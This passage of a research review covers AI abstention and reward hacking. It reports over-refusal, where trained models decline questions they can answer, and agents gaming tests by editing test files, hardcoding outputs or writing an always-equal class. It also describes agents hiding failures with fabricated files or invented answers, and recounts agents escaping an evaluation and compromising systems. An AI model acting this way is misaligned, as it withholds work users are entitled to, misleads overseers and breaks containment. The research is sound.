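By contrast, adding a refusal option with a short explanation to three agents without this training (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) raised their average abstention on unanswerable questions from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Almost all of the added abstentions replaced wrong answers. Qwen3-8B had few right answers to lose on one set of questions, where its wrong answers fell from 79.0% to 7.4% and its right answers from 4.3% to 1.9%.

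Chandradevan and colleagues report that accuracy on answerable questions didn't change, but their main experiment could not have found a change, because the search tool returned a refusal only when they had deleted the passages. Real tools would have to detect failed searches. The simplest detector the researchers tried returned a refusal for only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other, and it also returned refusals for some searches that had worked.

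The stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly ignored the refusal and answered from memory. They were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions without any supporting passage. A prompt instruction to answer "unknown" without evidence worked better on them than the refusal did, but it replaced more right answers than wrong ones with abstentions. On the first set of questions, the instruction raised Opus 5.5's abstention rate from 0.4% to 21.4%. Its right answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. The automatic scoring counts some correct answers as wrong, so these error rates are upper bounds. Answering from memory is not dishonest if the agent says so, and an instruction to disclose the source of each answer might preserve more of the correct answers.

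## Can abstention training teach a model to avoid hard tasks it could solve?

Abstention training removes some right answers along with the wrong ones, as any policy of abstaining when unsure would. It is a bigger problem if a model learns to decline tasks it can already do, or gives up on tasks it could have learned with practice.

Whether an abstention is a mistake depends on the scoring rule. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, a model that would be right 40% of the time should abstain, and a developer who would prefer an attempt needs to change the scores. If the model would be right 95% of the time and still abstains, the training has failed by the developer's own scoring rule. Deliberate underperformance, in which a model hides an ability in order to influence how people test or train it, is a separate problem, and none of the experiments below tested for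 it.

### Learning to decline from examples

Early methods trained models to imitate examples of declining to answer. R-Tuning, published in 2024, samples a model several times on each training question, replaces the answer with "I don't know" where the model seems uncertain, and fine-tunes the model on the result. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied R-Tuning to Llama 3.1 8B with NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 18.4%, and right answers from 38.7% to 24.8%.

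Accuracy fell much more on school science questions, which were not in the training data. It dropped from 81.7% to 10.3%, and the model abstained on 87.8% of the questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original answers only lowered accuracy to 77.6%, so most of the loss came from the "I don't know" examples. Researchers call this over-refusal. Gao and colleagues attribute it to models memorizing patterns of refusal instead of learning the limits of their knowledge.

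### How group training rewards giving up

Reinforcement learning could avoid this problem, since it scores the model's own current attempts. But GRPO compares each attempt with the group average, which can favor abstaining. Suppose a model abstains on three of eight attempts and fails the other five. Under the scores above, the average is −5/8 = −0.625. Each abstention is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it, so training makes the model more likely to abstain and less likely to try.

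If the model solves this problem 10% of the time, all five attempts will fail in 59% of such groups. Training reinforces the occasional success, but an attempt scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average and abstaining scores 0, so overall the model learns to abstain. That would be the right choice if the model's ability were fixed. But if practice would have raised its success rate to 60%, an attempt would eventually have averaged 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the model would have done better to keep trying. Agents that can end an episode can fall into the same exploration trap.

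If abstaining earned no more than a wrong answer, the same model would learn from this problem, because only groups of attempts that include a right answer would then affect the model. When each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a group of eight includes at least one right answer 57% of the time, and training then reinforces that answer.

Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from two models. Among the groups of responses that could influence abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, training favors abstaining whenever it scores higher than a wrong answer. They call the result an "abstention trap". When they trained Llama on batches of 64 questions, scoring correct answers +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, it soon abstained on everything and stopped learning, because all its responses then had the same score.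 Larger batches prevented the full collapse, but accuracy still fell early in training.

In the main comparison on NaturalQuestions, the model trained with these scores got 34.9% of questions right and 11.5% wrong, and abstained on 53.6%. The model trained without credit for abstaining got 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong. Under these scores, the abstaining model earns 23 points per 100 questions and the other earns 13. Many of the 21 right answers it lost per 100 questions were therefore worth giving up, and the size of the loss overstates how much it over-abstained.

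### Varying the exit reward

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the exit reward while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The team trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with eight attempts per question. For each exit reward, Chow's rule gives the confidence threshold below which a model should exit rather than answer.

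| Exit reward | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than ten points could be chance, but Granite's abstention rate rose by much more than that, from 7% to 78%. Before training and without an exit, Granite got 46.8% right, just under the 50% threshold at an exit reward of 0. Qwen3 got 67.5% right, above all four thresholds, and never collapsed.

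When trained with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite abstained on every question and earned 30 points per 100 questions, close to the best it could do under that scoring. The version trained with a reward of 0 would have earned 32 under the same scoring, a difference too small to detect with this test. Users would get no answers from the first version, so the mistake in this case was the developer's choice of exit reward.

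Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of competition mathematics problems, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with an exit reward of −0.25, it never abstained and got 66% right, up from about 50%.

### Varying the penalty for errors

*Honesty over Accuracy* kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty for wrong answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 4B on the two hardest levels of the same mathematics benchmark, and for Qwen3 1.7B on medical exam questions.

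| Penalty | Threshold | Mathematics: right / wrong / abstained | Medicine: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% / 11.4% / 0.1% | 50.1% / 49.9% / 0.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% / 6.3% / 6.1% | 31.9% / 21.9% / 46.2% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% / 6.1% / 8.2% | 15.9% / 5.2% / 78.9% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% / 5.2% / 13.0% | 6.3% / 0.9% / 92.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% / 2.8% / 34.4% | abstained on 99.6% |

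Under the scoring rule, the model was right to abstain on nearly all medical questions at a penalty of 10. No version of the model was more than 87% accurate on the questions it chose to answer, which is below the 91% threshold. At 10 points per error, the version trained at a penalty of 5 would have lost about 3 points per 100 questions, while abstaining on everything would have lost none.

A third set of experiments used logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, Qwen3 1.7B solved about 84% of them and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5%, got about 3% wrong and abstained on 19.5%. It abstained mostly on hard puzzles, declining about 60% of them and about 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard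 puzzles stayed above 95%.

With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle, which scores 0, although training could have found a better policy. The version trained at a penalty of 10 started from the same model and would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle even if errors had lost 20 points. The formatting rules probably contributed to this failure. A response that ran past the length limit lost one and a half times the penalty, or 30 points, and before training the model overran on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. Attempts therefore lost many points on average at first, even on puzzles the model could later have solved.

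The same distinction applies to individual puzzles. The unpenalized model solved one puzzle in 87.5% of its attempts, and the model with a penalty of 10 always declined it. Declining was correct if that model's chance of success was similar, because the threshold for answering was 91%. But it also declined 72% of the time on a puzzle that the unpenalized model solved in every attempt. In one transcript, it followed the same reasoning as the unpenalized model and gave up one step before the solution.

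Of 44 abstentions that the researchers read, 59% cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long." The prompt had told the model to abstain if a puzzle seemed too complex or wouldn't fit within the length limit, so the model may have been repeating its instructions rather than avoiding puzzles it could solve.

### Forcing an answer after a collapse

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to test whether a model that stops answering has lost its ability. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mix of factual questions it usually got right and others it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model had to begin each response with a marker for answering or refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that it would answer and could also force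 it to.

One experiment tracked 500 questions that the model knew well and had not trained on. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from essentially 100% to below 1%. Through 8,000 steps, it still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. All three repeats of the experiment had the same result.

The collapse in answering came from the reward signal on questions the model did badly on. When Che and colleagues removed only that signal in a control run, the median probability of answering the well-known questions stayed at 100%. Training on the first group affected the second because the model uses the same weights for every question, so it can't adjust its abstention on each one separately. A general reluctance to answer is also quicker to learn than the difference between the two kinds of question.

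The reluctance then preserves itself. If p is the probability of answering and m is the average gain from answering instead of abstaining, the push that training gives toward answering is proportional to

p(1 − p) × m.

If the model gets a question right 95% of the time and the penalty for errors is 3, m is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8. When p is 50%, the push is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. When p is 0.002%, the level the model eventually reached, the push is about 12,500 times weaker. Developers often add a training term that pulls a model back toward its original behavior, but Che and colleagues proved that the same factor, p(1 − p), weakens this pull too. This mechanism explains how a model can withhold an answer it knows without intending to underperform.

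The collapse isn't always permanent. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. The median probability then recovered to 100%, but the average was only 65%, so the model still declined many questions it could answer. The puzzle experiment with a penalty of 20 lasted only 312 steps, too few to show whether that model would have recovered.

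In this analysis, a model can collapse only if its average accuracy on the training questions is below the threshold for answering. Granite on medical questions and Llama on NaturalQuestions both met this condition. Qwen3.5 on mathematics also met it narrowly at a penalty of 10 (88.5% accuracy against a 91% threshold) but still answered most problems, so the condition isn't sufficient. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided runaway abstention because its training questions didn't meet the condition. The models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and it is unknown how easily larger ones would collapse.

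### Abstention spreads to other subjects

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a model that learned to abstain on factual questions abstains on other tasks. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on NaturalQuestions with scores of +1, 0 and −1.

| Test | Before: right / wrong / abstained | After: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical questions | 55.8% / 43.9% / 0.3% | 39.0% / 4.0% / 57.0% |
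| Varied reasoning tasks | 64.3% / 33.6% / 2.1% | 53.4% / 18.5% / 28.1% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 83.7% / 15.8% / 0.5% | 85.5% / 11.5% / 3.0% |

The habit of abstaining spread to reasoning tasks, where missing facts are less often the problem. For every 100 of these tasks, the model gave about 11 fewer right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones. When it was trained on the same questions without credit for abstaining, it got 63.2% right, so the exit accounts for nearly all of the lost right answers. Abstention training hardly affected its results on grade-school mathematics, where it was already strong.

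Both useful selectivity and near-total abstention can transfer to a kind of question the model wasn't trained on. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, medical models trained only on short recall questions were also tested on long clinical case descriptions. At a penalty of 5, the model answered 7.3% of the recall questions and 5.6% of the case descriptions, with about 86% accuracy on both. At a penalty of 10, it abstained on nearly all of the case descriptions too.

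### Supervised training first

One repair is to teach the model the task from examples before reinforcement learning begins, so that its early attempts succeed more often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Qwen2.5 7B agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. Without supervised training, an exit reward of 0.05 led the agent to abstain 99.9% of the time. With no exit reward, the same agent got 49.3% right, so it was abstaining for 0.05 points per question when it could have averaged about 0.49 by answering. GRPO's normalization makes this possible because it can hide how small an exit reward is, as it can the size of a penalty.

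After supervised training on 5,000 successful searches, the agent no longer collapsed. With an exit reward of 0.2, it answered 48.8% of questions correctly and abstained on 23.9%. With a reward of 0.8, it answered 42.6% correctly and abstained on 44.1%. At the lower reward, the agent still abstained somewhat too often. Per 100 questions, it abstained 23 more times and gave about 6 fewer right answers than a version with no exit reward. Those extra questions were worth about 0.28 points each when answered, more than the 0.2 for abstaining.

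The effect of abstention training depends heavily on what the examples teach. Jha and colleagues trained Granite to abstain on mathematics problems. They first fine-tuned it in the style of R-Tuning, with "I don't know" as the answer to questions it had got wrong, and then used reinforcement learning with different rewards for abstaining.

| Exit reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
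| −0.95 | 25.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% |
| −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| −0.25 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% |
| 0 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 96.1% |

At −0.25, the version without this fine-tuning got 66% right. Under the stated scores, it earned 32 points per 100 problems while the fine-tuned version lost 22, so the fine-tuned version abstained too often. The first row suggests that the fine-tuning also damaged the model's ability, because the fine-tuned version got only 25.2% right even when it answered nearly everything, compared with about 50% before any training.

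They also fine-tuned Granite on medical questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". At an exit reward of 0, the model abstained on 73% of questions and was 48% accurate on the rest, barely above its original 46.8%. It had learned to abstain often without learning which questions to abstain on.

### Tying the exit reward to ability

Zhang and colleagues proposed an exit reward that depends on how well the model could already answer each question. Before abstention training, they estimate the share p of attempts that succeed. The basic exit reward is

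1 − p^γ,

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. For a question with p = 0.1, the exit reward is 0.9 when γ is 1 and about 0.37 when γ is 0.2. An agent whose ability hasn't changed scores higher by answering when p is above 50% in the first case and above about 25% in the second.

A second rule lowers the exit reward during training if the agent abstains more often in a batch than the estimates predict. The reward falls to −1 if the agent abstains on everything, which is worse than the 0 it gets for a wrong answer. This rule probably prevents collapse. Without supervised training, the agent with γ = 0.2 got 45.9% right and abstained on 24.6%, instead of abstaining on everything.

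After supervised training, the model with the adjusted exit reward got 52.9% right and 27.9% wrong, while the version with a fixed exit reward of 0.2 got 48.8% right and 27.3% wrong. The adjusted reward gave about four more right answers per 100 questions with almost no increase in errors. But it is largest for declining the hardest questions, the ones the model most needs to practice. On the problem with a 10% chance of success, exiting earns 0.37 and trying earns an average of 0.1, so the reward favors exiting even if practice would have raised that chance to 60%.

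### Delaying the exit

Developers can also let the model practice answering before rewarding abstention on every question. Gao and colleagues combined this with a reward for abstaining that depends on the model's current group of eight attempts. Abstaining scores +1 if none of the attempts is right and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one is. In the first stage of training, half the questions use this rule and the other half give credit only for right answers. In the second stage, all questions use the rule.

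On NaturalQuestions, introducing the group rule gradually raised Llama's right answers from 34.9% with the fixed scores to 42.7%, and its wrong answers from 11.5% to 16.7%. Using the group rule from the start gave 36.0% right answers, so most of the gain came from introducing it gradually. Withholding all credit for abstaining until a second stage didn't work. After the first stage, the model never said "I don't know", so the second stage had no abstentions to reward, and the model ended with 44.5% wrong answers.

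The rule also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a question on each attempt fails all four attempts 66% of the time, and the rule then treats the question as beyond the model's ability. With eight attempts, this happens 43% of the time. When Gao and colleagues cut the number of attempts from eight to four, the share of correct answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2%.

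Under the original scores of +1, 0 and −1, the repair raises Llama's total only slightly, from 23 to 26 points per 100 questions. It lowers Qwen2.5 7B's total from 7 to 2, because the additional answers were more often wrong than right. The repair makes models more willing to answer, which is an improvement only if the developer values right answers more than those scores imply.

### Abstaining only after training

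Che and colleagues recommend removing the exit from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a threshold applied afterward determines which answers are released. They reward both accurate confidence and right answers, and show that the reward for right answers must carry enough weight. If only accurate confidence counted, a model could raise its score by getting hard questions wrong on purpose. A model that was right 30% of the time and said so would score 0.79 on average, while one that deliberately answered wrong and reported 0% confidence would score 1.

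With the combined reward, the share of questions on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so these results don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

*Honesty over Accuracy* tested stated confidence on mathematics, using the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. At a penalty of 10, applying the 91% threshold to the model's stated confidence gave 42.7% correct answers and 54.7% abstentions. The model trained directly to abstain at that penalty answered 62.9% correctly and abstained on 34.4%, with nearly the same number of errors. A separate threshold avoids the collapse, but a model that understates its confidence will still withhold many correct answers.

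### Passing declined tasks on

A developer can also accept the abstentions and try the declined tasks again. *Honesty over Accuracy* gave the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 attempts at each puzzle, stopping at the first answer. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong ones from about 3% to 7%, so the model could solve most of the puzzles it had first declined. Majority voting over repeated attempts raised the unpenalized model's accuracy only to about 88%, so the abstentions were useful for discarding bad attempts.

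On mathematics, each declined problem went to the next in a series of models trained with lower and lower penalties, from 10 down to 0. This took an average of 1.58 attempts per problem and raised right answers from 62.9% to 90.0%. It also raised wrong answers from 2.8% to 10.0%, close to the 11.4% for the unpenalized model alone. Stopping before the unpenalized model kept wrong answers to 6.9%, with 88.5% right and 4.6% unanswered. The first model still declines as many problems as before, so the approach only works where a second attempt or another model is available.

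## Do agents cheat less when they can report a broken task?

Passing a declined task to another model doesn't help if the task is broken. When a coding agent's tests contradict its instructions, no program that follows the instructions can pass the tests. The agent can cheat, submit work that fails, or report the problem. Several experiments have made reporting easier and counted how often agents still cheated. None of them trained the agents or rewarded them for reporting, so the agents acted on the prompt and on habits from previous training, not on the payoffs calculated earlier.

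### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The researchers took two existing benchmarks, one of algorithm problems and one of repairs to real software repositories, and had a language model alter the tests. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected value, so a test might require f(2) to equal 5 when the instructions imply 4. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the correct test and added a contradictory one, so f(2) had to equal both 4 and 5. Each version has 349 repository tasks, after the researchers removed those that could still be passed with the original fix or with no change at all.

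Agents could edit the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting repository tasks and 76% of the one-off tasks.

The models were told to stop but had no action that ended the run. In one transcript, GPT-5 noticed the contradiction, left the tests alone and submitted a correct program, which scored zero. After five failed submissions, it wrote a class that counted as equal to any string, so both tests passed. In another transcript, o3 recognized that the test was contradictory but reasoned that its job was to fix the issue and that it couldn't just stop.

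The researchers then let an agent that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting "flag_for_human_intervention". On the conflicting repository tasks, this option cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate, initially 50%, fell much less. The researchers call the performance loss on the unaltered benchmark relatively small.

Ending a run also removes later chances to cheat, but this probably explains little of the drop. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all the models on these tasks only from 33% to 38%. Stricter wording in the prompt doesn't explain much either. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting repository tasks under a looser prompt. The stricter prompt lowered that rate by 12 percentage points, and adding the exit, with its own instructions, lowered it by another 45.

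On the conflicting version of the algorithm problems, the strictest prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% without offering a special phrase for ending the run. With the same prompt, o3 still cheated on 33% of the problems. How much a separate exit adds therefore depends on the model and the task.

Claude Opus 4.1 cheated mostly by editing tests, so making the test files read-only worked well against it. However, an agent that can read the tests can still write the expected outputs into its program. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but worsened results on the unaltered tasks, because agents also use tests to find their mistakes.

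### A reporting channel and a written policy

Gomez studied tasks that an agent can solve honestly but whose checkers are faulty. Most of the nine competition programming problems allow any valid answer, but the checkers accept only one stored answer. In one case, the stored answer included the contest date, which no sensible algorithm would produce. An agent with a correct program could therefore fail the tests and have an incentive to hardcode the expected output or edit the test files.

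Eight models attempted each problem five times in each condition, for 360 runs per condition. In four of the conditions, models had a tool for reporting problems to a human reviewer, a written policy that prohibited reward hacking, both, or neither. In the fifth, Gomez added only a short passage against reward hacking to the prompt.

A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or edited the test files, even if its final program was correct. Because the original checkers were unreliable, Gomez measured correctness with new ones that a language model wrote from the problem statements. A second model wrote its own versions, and the two sets of checkers never differed on what made an answer correct.

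| Condition | Reward hacking | Correct solutions | Runs with a report | Cost per run, relative to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 50.6% | not available | 1.00 |
| Channel only | 15.0% | 53.6% | 16.4% | 1.04 |
| Policy only | 9.7% | 53.1% | not available | 1.14 |
| Both | 5.3% | 52.5% | 26.4% | 0.96 |
| Prompt passage only | 16.9% | 50.3% | not available | 1.11 |

Reward hacking fell without a visible drop in honest work. With both measures, the solve rate rose by 1.9 points (95% confidence interval −5.4 to +9.2), so a small loss is still possible. Runs averaged 37.1 messages with neither measure and 34.9 with both, a difference that could easily be chance. They averaged 40.4 messages with the policy alone and 46.4 with the prompt passage alone. Gomez suggests that agents deliberate longer when they know cheating is prohibited but have no constructive alternative.

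The channel reduced hardcoding and test editing by similar proportions. The policy reduced hardcoding from 50 runs to 12, but test editing only from 35 to 23.

The models also differed a lot. With both measures, six of the eight stopped reward hacking entirely, and the 19 remaining cases all came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the channel alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate rose from 24.4% to 28.9%. That is a change from 11 to 13 runs out of 45, so it may be chance, but the rate was also higher with the policy alone (31.1%) and with the prompt passage (48.9%). Only the combination lowered it, to 17.8%, and the model never filed a report in that condition, so the improvement didn't come from using the channel.

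### Did reports take the place of cheating?

Agents filed 154 reports, and only two came from runs with reward hacking. In both, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a hardcoded answer and also reported the problem. If each model's reports had been spread at random over its runs in each condition, about 17 would have come from runs with reward hacking. Gomez concludes that the reporting channel leads agents to report problems instead of cheating.

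The pattern alone doesn't show that reporting replaced cheating, because the agents that reported may not have been about to cheat. With the reporting channel alone, agents filed 59 reports, while the number of runs with reward hacking fell by 31, from 85 to 54. Even if a report replaced every avoided hack, roughly half of the reports came from runs that would have been honest anyway. Those reports didn't prevent any cheating, but they are still useful because developers can learn about defects from them.

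Adding the reporting channel alone reduced hacking, but this could be entirely because agents filed reports in runs they would otherwise have hacked. No model's count of hacked runs fell by more than the number of reports it filed. Claude Fable 5, for instance, went from five hacked runs to none and filed five reports. The figures are therefore no evidence that the channel made agents more honest in runs where they didn't use it, although a small effect of this kind could have gone undetected.

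Agents could also have reported problems instead of trying to solve them. Gomez's tool did not end the run, and it returned a message saying that the agent could leave its program as it was or submit its best attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reported most often, filed 24 reports in 45 runs with both measures, and in ten of the runs with reports it also submitted a correct solution. On two problems that Gomez examined, its runs with reports were longer than its typical runs without them. That is some evidence that it did not give up early, though an agent may be more likely to report a problem after struggling with it for a long time. Better evidence is that the model submitted a correct solution in 24 of its 45 runs with both measures and in 25 of 45 with neither.

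### How much did the channel itself contribute?

The experiment can't separate the effect of having the reporting channel from the effect of being told to prefer it. The prompt for the channel described reporting as "always preferable to gaming the tests", and the tool's description repeated the point. In the condition with both measures, the prompt also included statements that agents must report a conflict with the policy instead of proceeding, and that reporting would not count as failing the task. Instructions seem to matter a great deal, because the rate with only a prompt passage was 16.9%, close to the 15.0% with the channel.

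The comparison also depends on what counts as reward hacking. Agents edited test files in 95 runs across the four main conditions, and in 70 of those runs they tampered with a faulty checker but still submitted a correct program. The following rates leave out edits that came with a correct program.

| Condition | All reward hacking | Without edits that came with a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 15.3% |
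| Channel only | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Policy only | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Both | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Prompt passage only | 16.9% | 7.8% |

On the narrower count, the prompt passage did better than the channel, and adding the channel to the policy prevented only four more cases in 360 runs. The broader count is still reasonable, because a developer would want to know that an agent had changed the tests, and agents mentioned the edit in their submissions in only three of the 95 runs. But adding the channel to the policy mostly reduced unauthorized edits by agents that had the right answer.

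The baseline may also be somewhat too high. Gomez screened 14 models without either measure, kept those that hacked in at least 8% of runs, and reused those rates as the baseline. A model that barely reached the cutoff by chance would probably have hacked less often if rerun under the same conditions. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, hacked in four of 45 runs, the minimum to qualify. This can't explain the differences between the other conditions, because selection affected only the baseline runs.

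A larger gap is that Gomez tested sound problems only without the reporting channel. Agents almost never hacked on these problems, but it is unknown how often they would have filed false reports or abandoned their work if they had had the channel. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found that 153 of the 154 reports named the real defect. But every problem in those conditions had a defect, so this figure is little evidence of how often agents would raise false alarms on sound tasks. Gomez also remarks that some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports concerned problems with no known defect, which is hard to reconcile with the judge's finding that all 43 of Gemini's reports were accurate.

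The best evidence on sound tasks comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that an escalation tool changed success on ordinary software repairs by at most 3.9 points. Their tool ended the run, so their agents could give up more easily than Gomez's could. The two experiments make it plausible that giving agents a way to report broken tasks can reduce cheating without greatly lowering success on sound tasks, but neither measured both effects with the same tool. A direct test would include both sound and broken tasks, with the tool described neutrally in some runs and recommended in others.

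In an earlier study, Gomez gave ten models an escalation channel in a scenario where an agent could use blackmail, and the rate of harmful actions fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. The result suggests the approach can work outside coding, but it doesn't show how agents would use the channel on routine work.

### When agents hide that they failed

An agent can report a problem without a special tool by describing it in its final answer. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested how often agents do this. They gave 11 models 200 simple tasks and put ordinary obstacles in the way, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The user could see only the final answer.

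They define *upward deception* as a final report that implies more success than the agent achieved. If Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, g is the user's goal, R is the final report and τ is the record of what the agent actually did, deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

The definition covers a confident guess as well as a deliberate lie, since both leave the user believing that the task succeeded.

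| Obstacle | Average share of runs with a hidden failure | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | 76.4% | 55.0% to 90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90.0% |
| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% | 30.0% to 97.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

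In the third row, a hidden failure means that the agent silently used the nearby file as if it were the right one. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and analyzed it as if it were real. When the document didn't exist, this happened in 45% of runs on average, not counting runs where the agent gave any hint that the file was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files but labelled them as synthetic, so its rate was zero.

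The agents often had the information they needed to be honest. In one log, an agent recorded that it had found no dose for a drug, then gave the user a specific number with a plausible explanation.

Developers can unintentionally remove an agent's way to report a failure by requiring a specific answer format. Many of the tasks required agents to choose from a list or reply in a fixed format, which left no obvious place to report a failure. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement from tasks with a broken reading tool or an inadequate file and retested three models. Hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

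Explicitly telling the three models not to guess and to report problems also helped. Their rates fell from 63.8% to 25.0%, 83.3% to 50.0% and 77.5% to 30.0%, but many failures remained hidden. The experiment did not include a dedicated reporting tool, so it can't show whether one would have worked better.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but Gomez found that newer ones also often noticed problems without telling the user. Across all five conditions, agents expressed a concern about the test setup in their reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but mentioned one in the submitted answer in only 11.8%. When the reporting channel was available, monitoring the agents' reasoning and comments identified the real defect in 38.2% of runs, and adding their reports raised this to 48.3%. A reporting channel can therefore provide useful information even where it prevents little cheating.

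### What OpenAI concluded from its July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its account of the causes. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on it.

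The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

This is strong evidence that hard tasks were central to the incident, but weaker evidence that an exit would have prevented it. OpenAI did not compare agents that could stop safely with agents that couldn't. Many of the agents had also already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They continued because they believed the grader would check how they had found it, although OpenAI's version of the grader didn't. An option to declare the task impossible might not have helped them. Gomez argues that if the agents had reported what they believed about the grader, a person could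 have corrected the mistake.

OpenAI's proposed remedy is to train agents to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is corrupted, broken or impossible. It is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders also reward the agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping when necessary.

Training could address a cause of cheating that an exit in the prompt doesn't remove. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect evaluation code and probe the limits of tools became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and that training then reinforced them. An escalation channel added afterward has to counteract that habit. Gomez suggests such habits might explain why the two Gemini models kept hacking, but the experiment can't separate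 the effect of trained habits from that of other differences between models.

### Paying more for a defect report than for a pass

One untested proposal is to reward agents during training for reporting any way to cheat that they discover. If reviewers accepted the report, the agent would score more than it would for passing the task, perhaps 1.1 points instead of 1. The developer would then repair the task or remove it from training.

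The bonus is necessary because an undetected hack earns the same point as a real pass. With a 10% bonus, an accurate report earns 1.1 points if reviewers accept it and zero if they don't, so reporting beats an undetected hack on average only if reviewers accept more than 91% of accurate reports. Reporting averages 1.045 points at 95% acceptance and 0.99 at 90%. If the developer catches one hack in ten and scores it zero, the threshold falls to 82%.

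Reviewers need a way to check reports that is easier than solving the task. The agent could submit two programs that don't solve the problem and are nearly identical, except that one contains the exploit. If only the one with the exploit passes, the defect is real. For a checker like those in Gomez's experiment, the agent could instead show that the tests reject a demonstrably valid answer. Several language models could examine the evidence first, and a person could then check the reports they accept.

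As with any verified exit, agents could benefit from reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers accept 10% of false reports, a false report earns 0.11 points on average. An honest attempt at a sound task earns less than that when its chance of success is below 11%.

Under the proposal, an occasional rejected report would earn no reward or penalty, and the agent would get the same task again without the option to report. This retry works like a forced-answer test during training. Reviewers would compare the new submission with the report, and the agent would lose many points if it had used the exploit it described.

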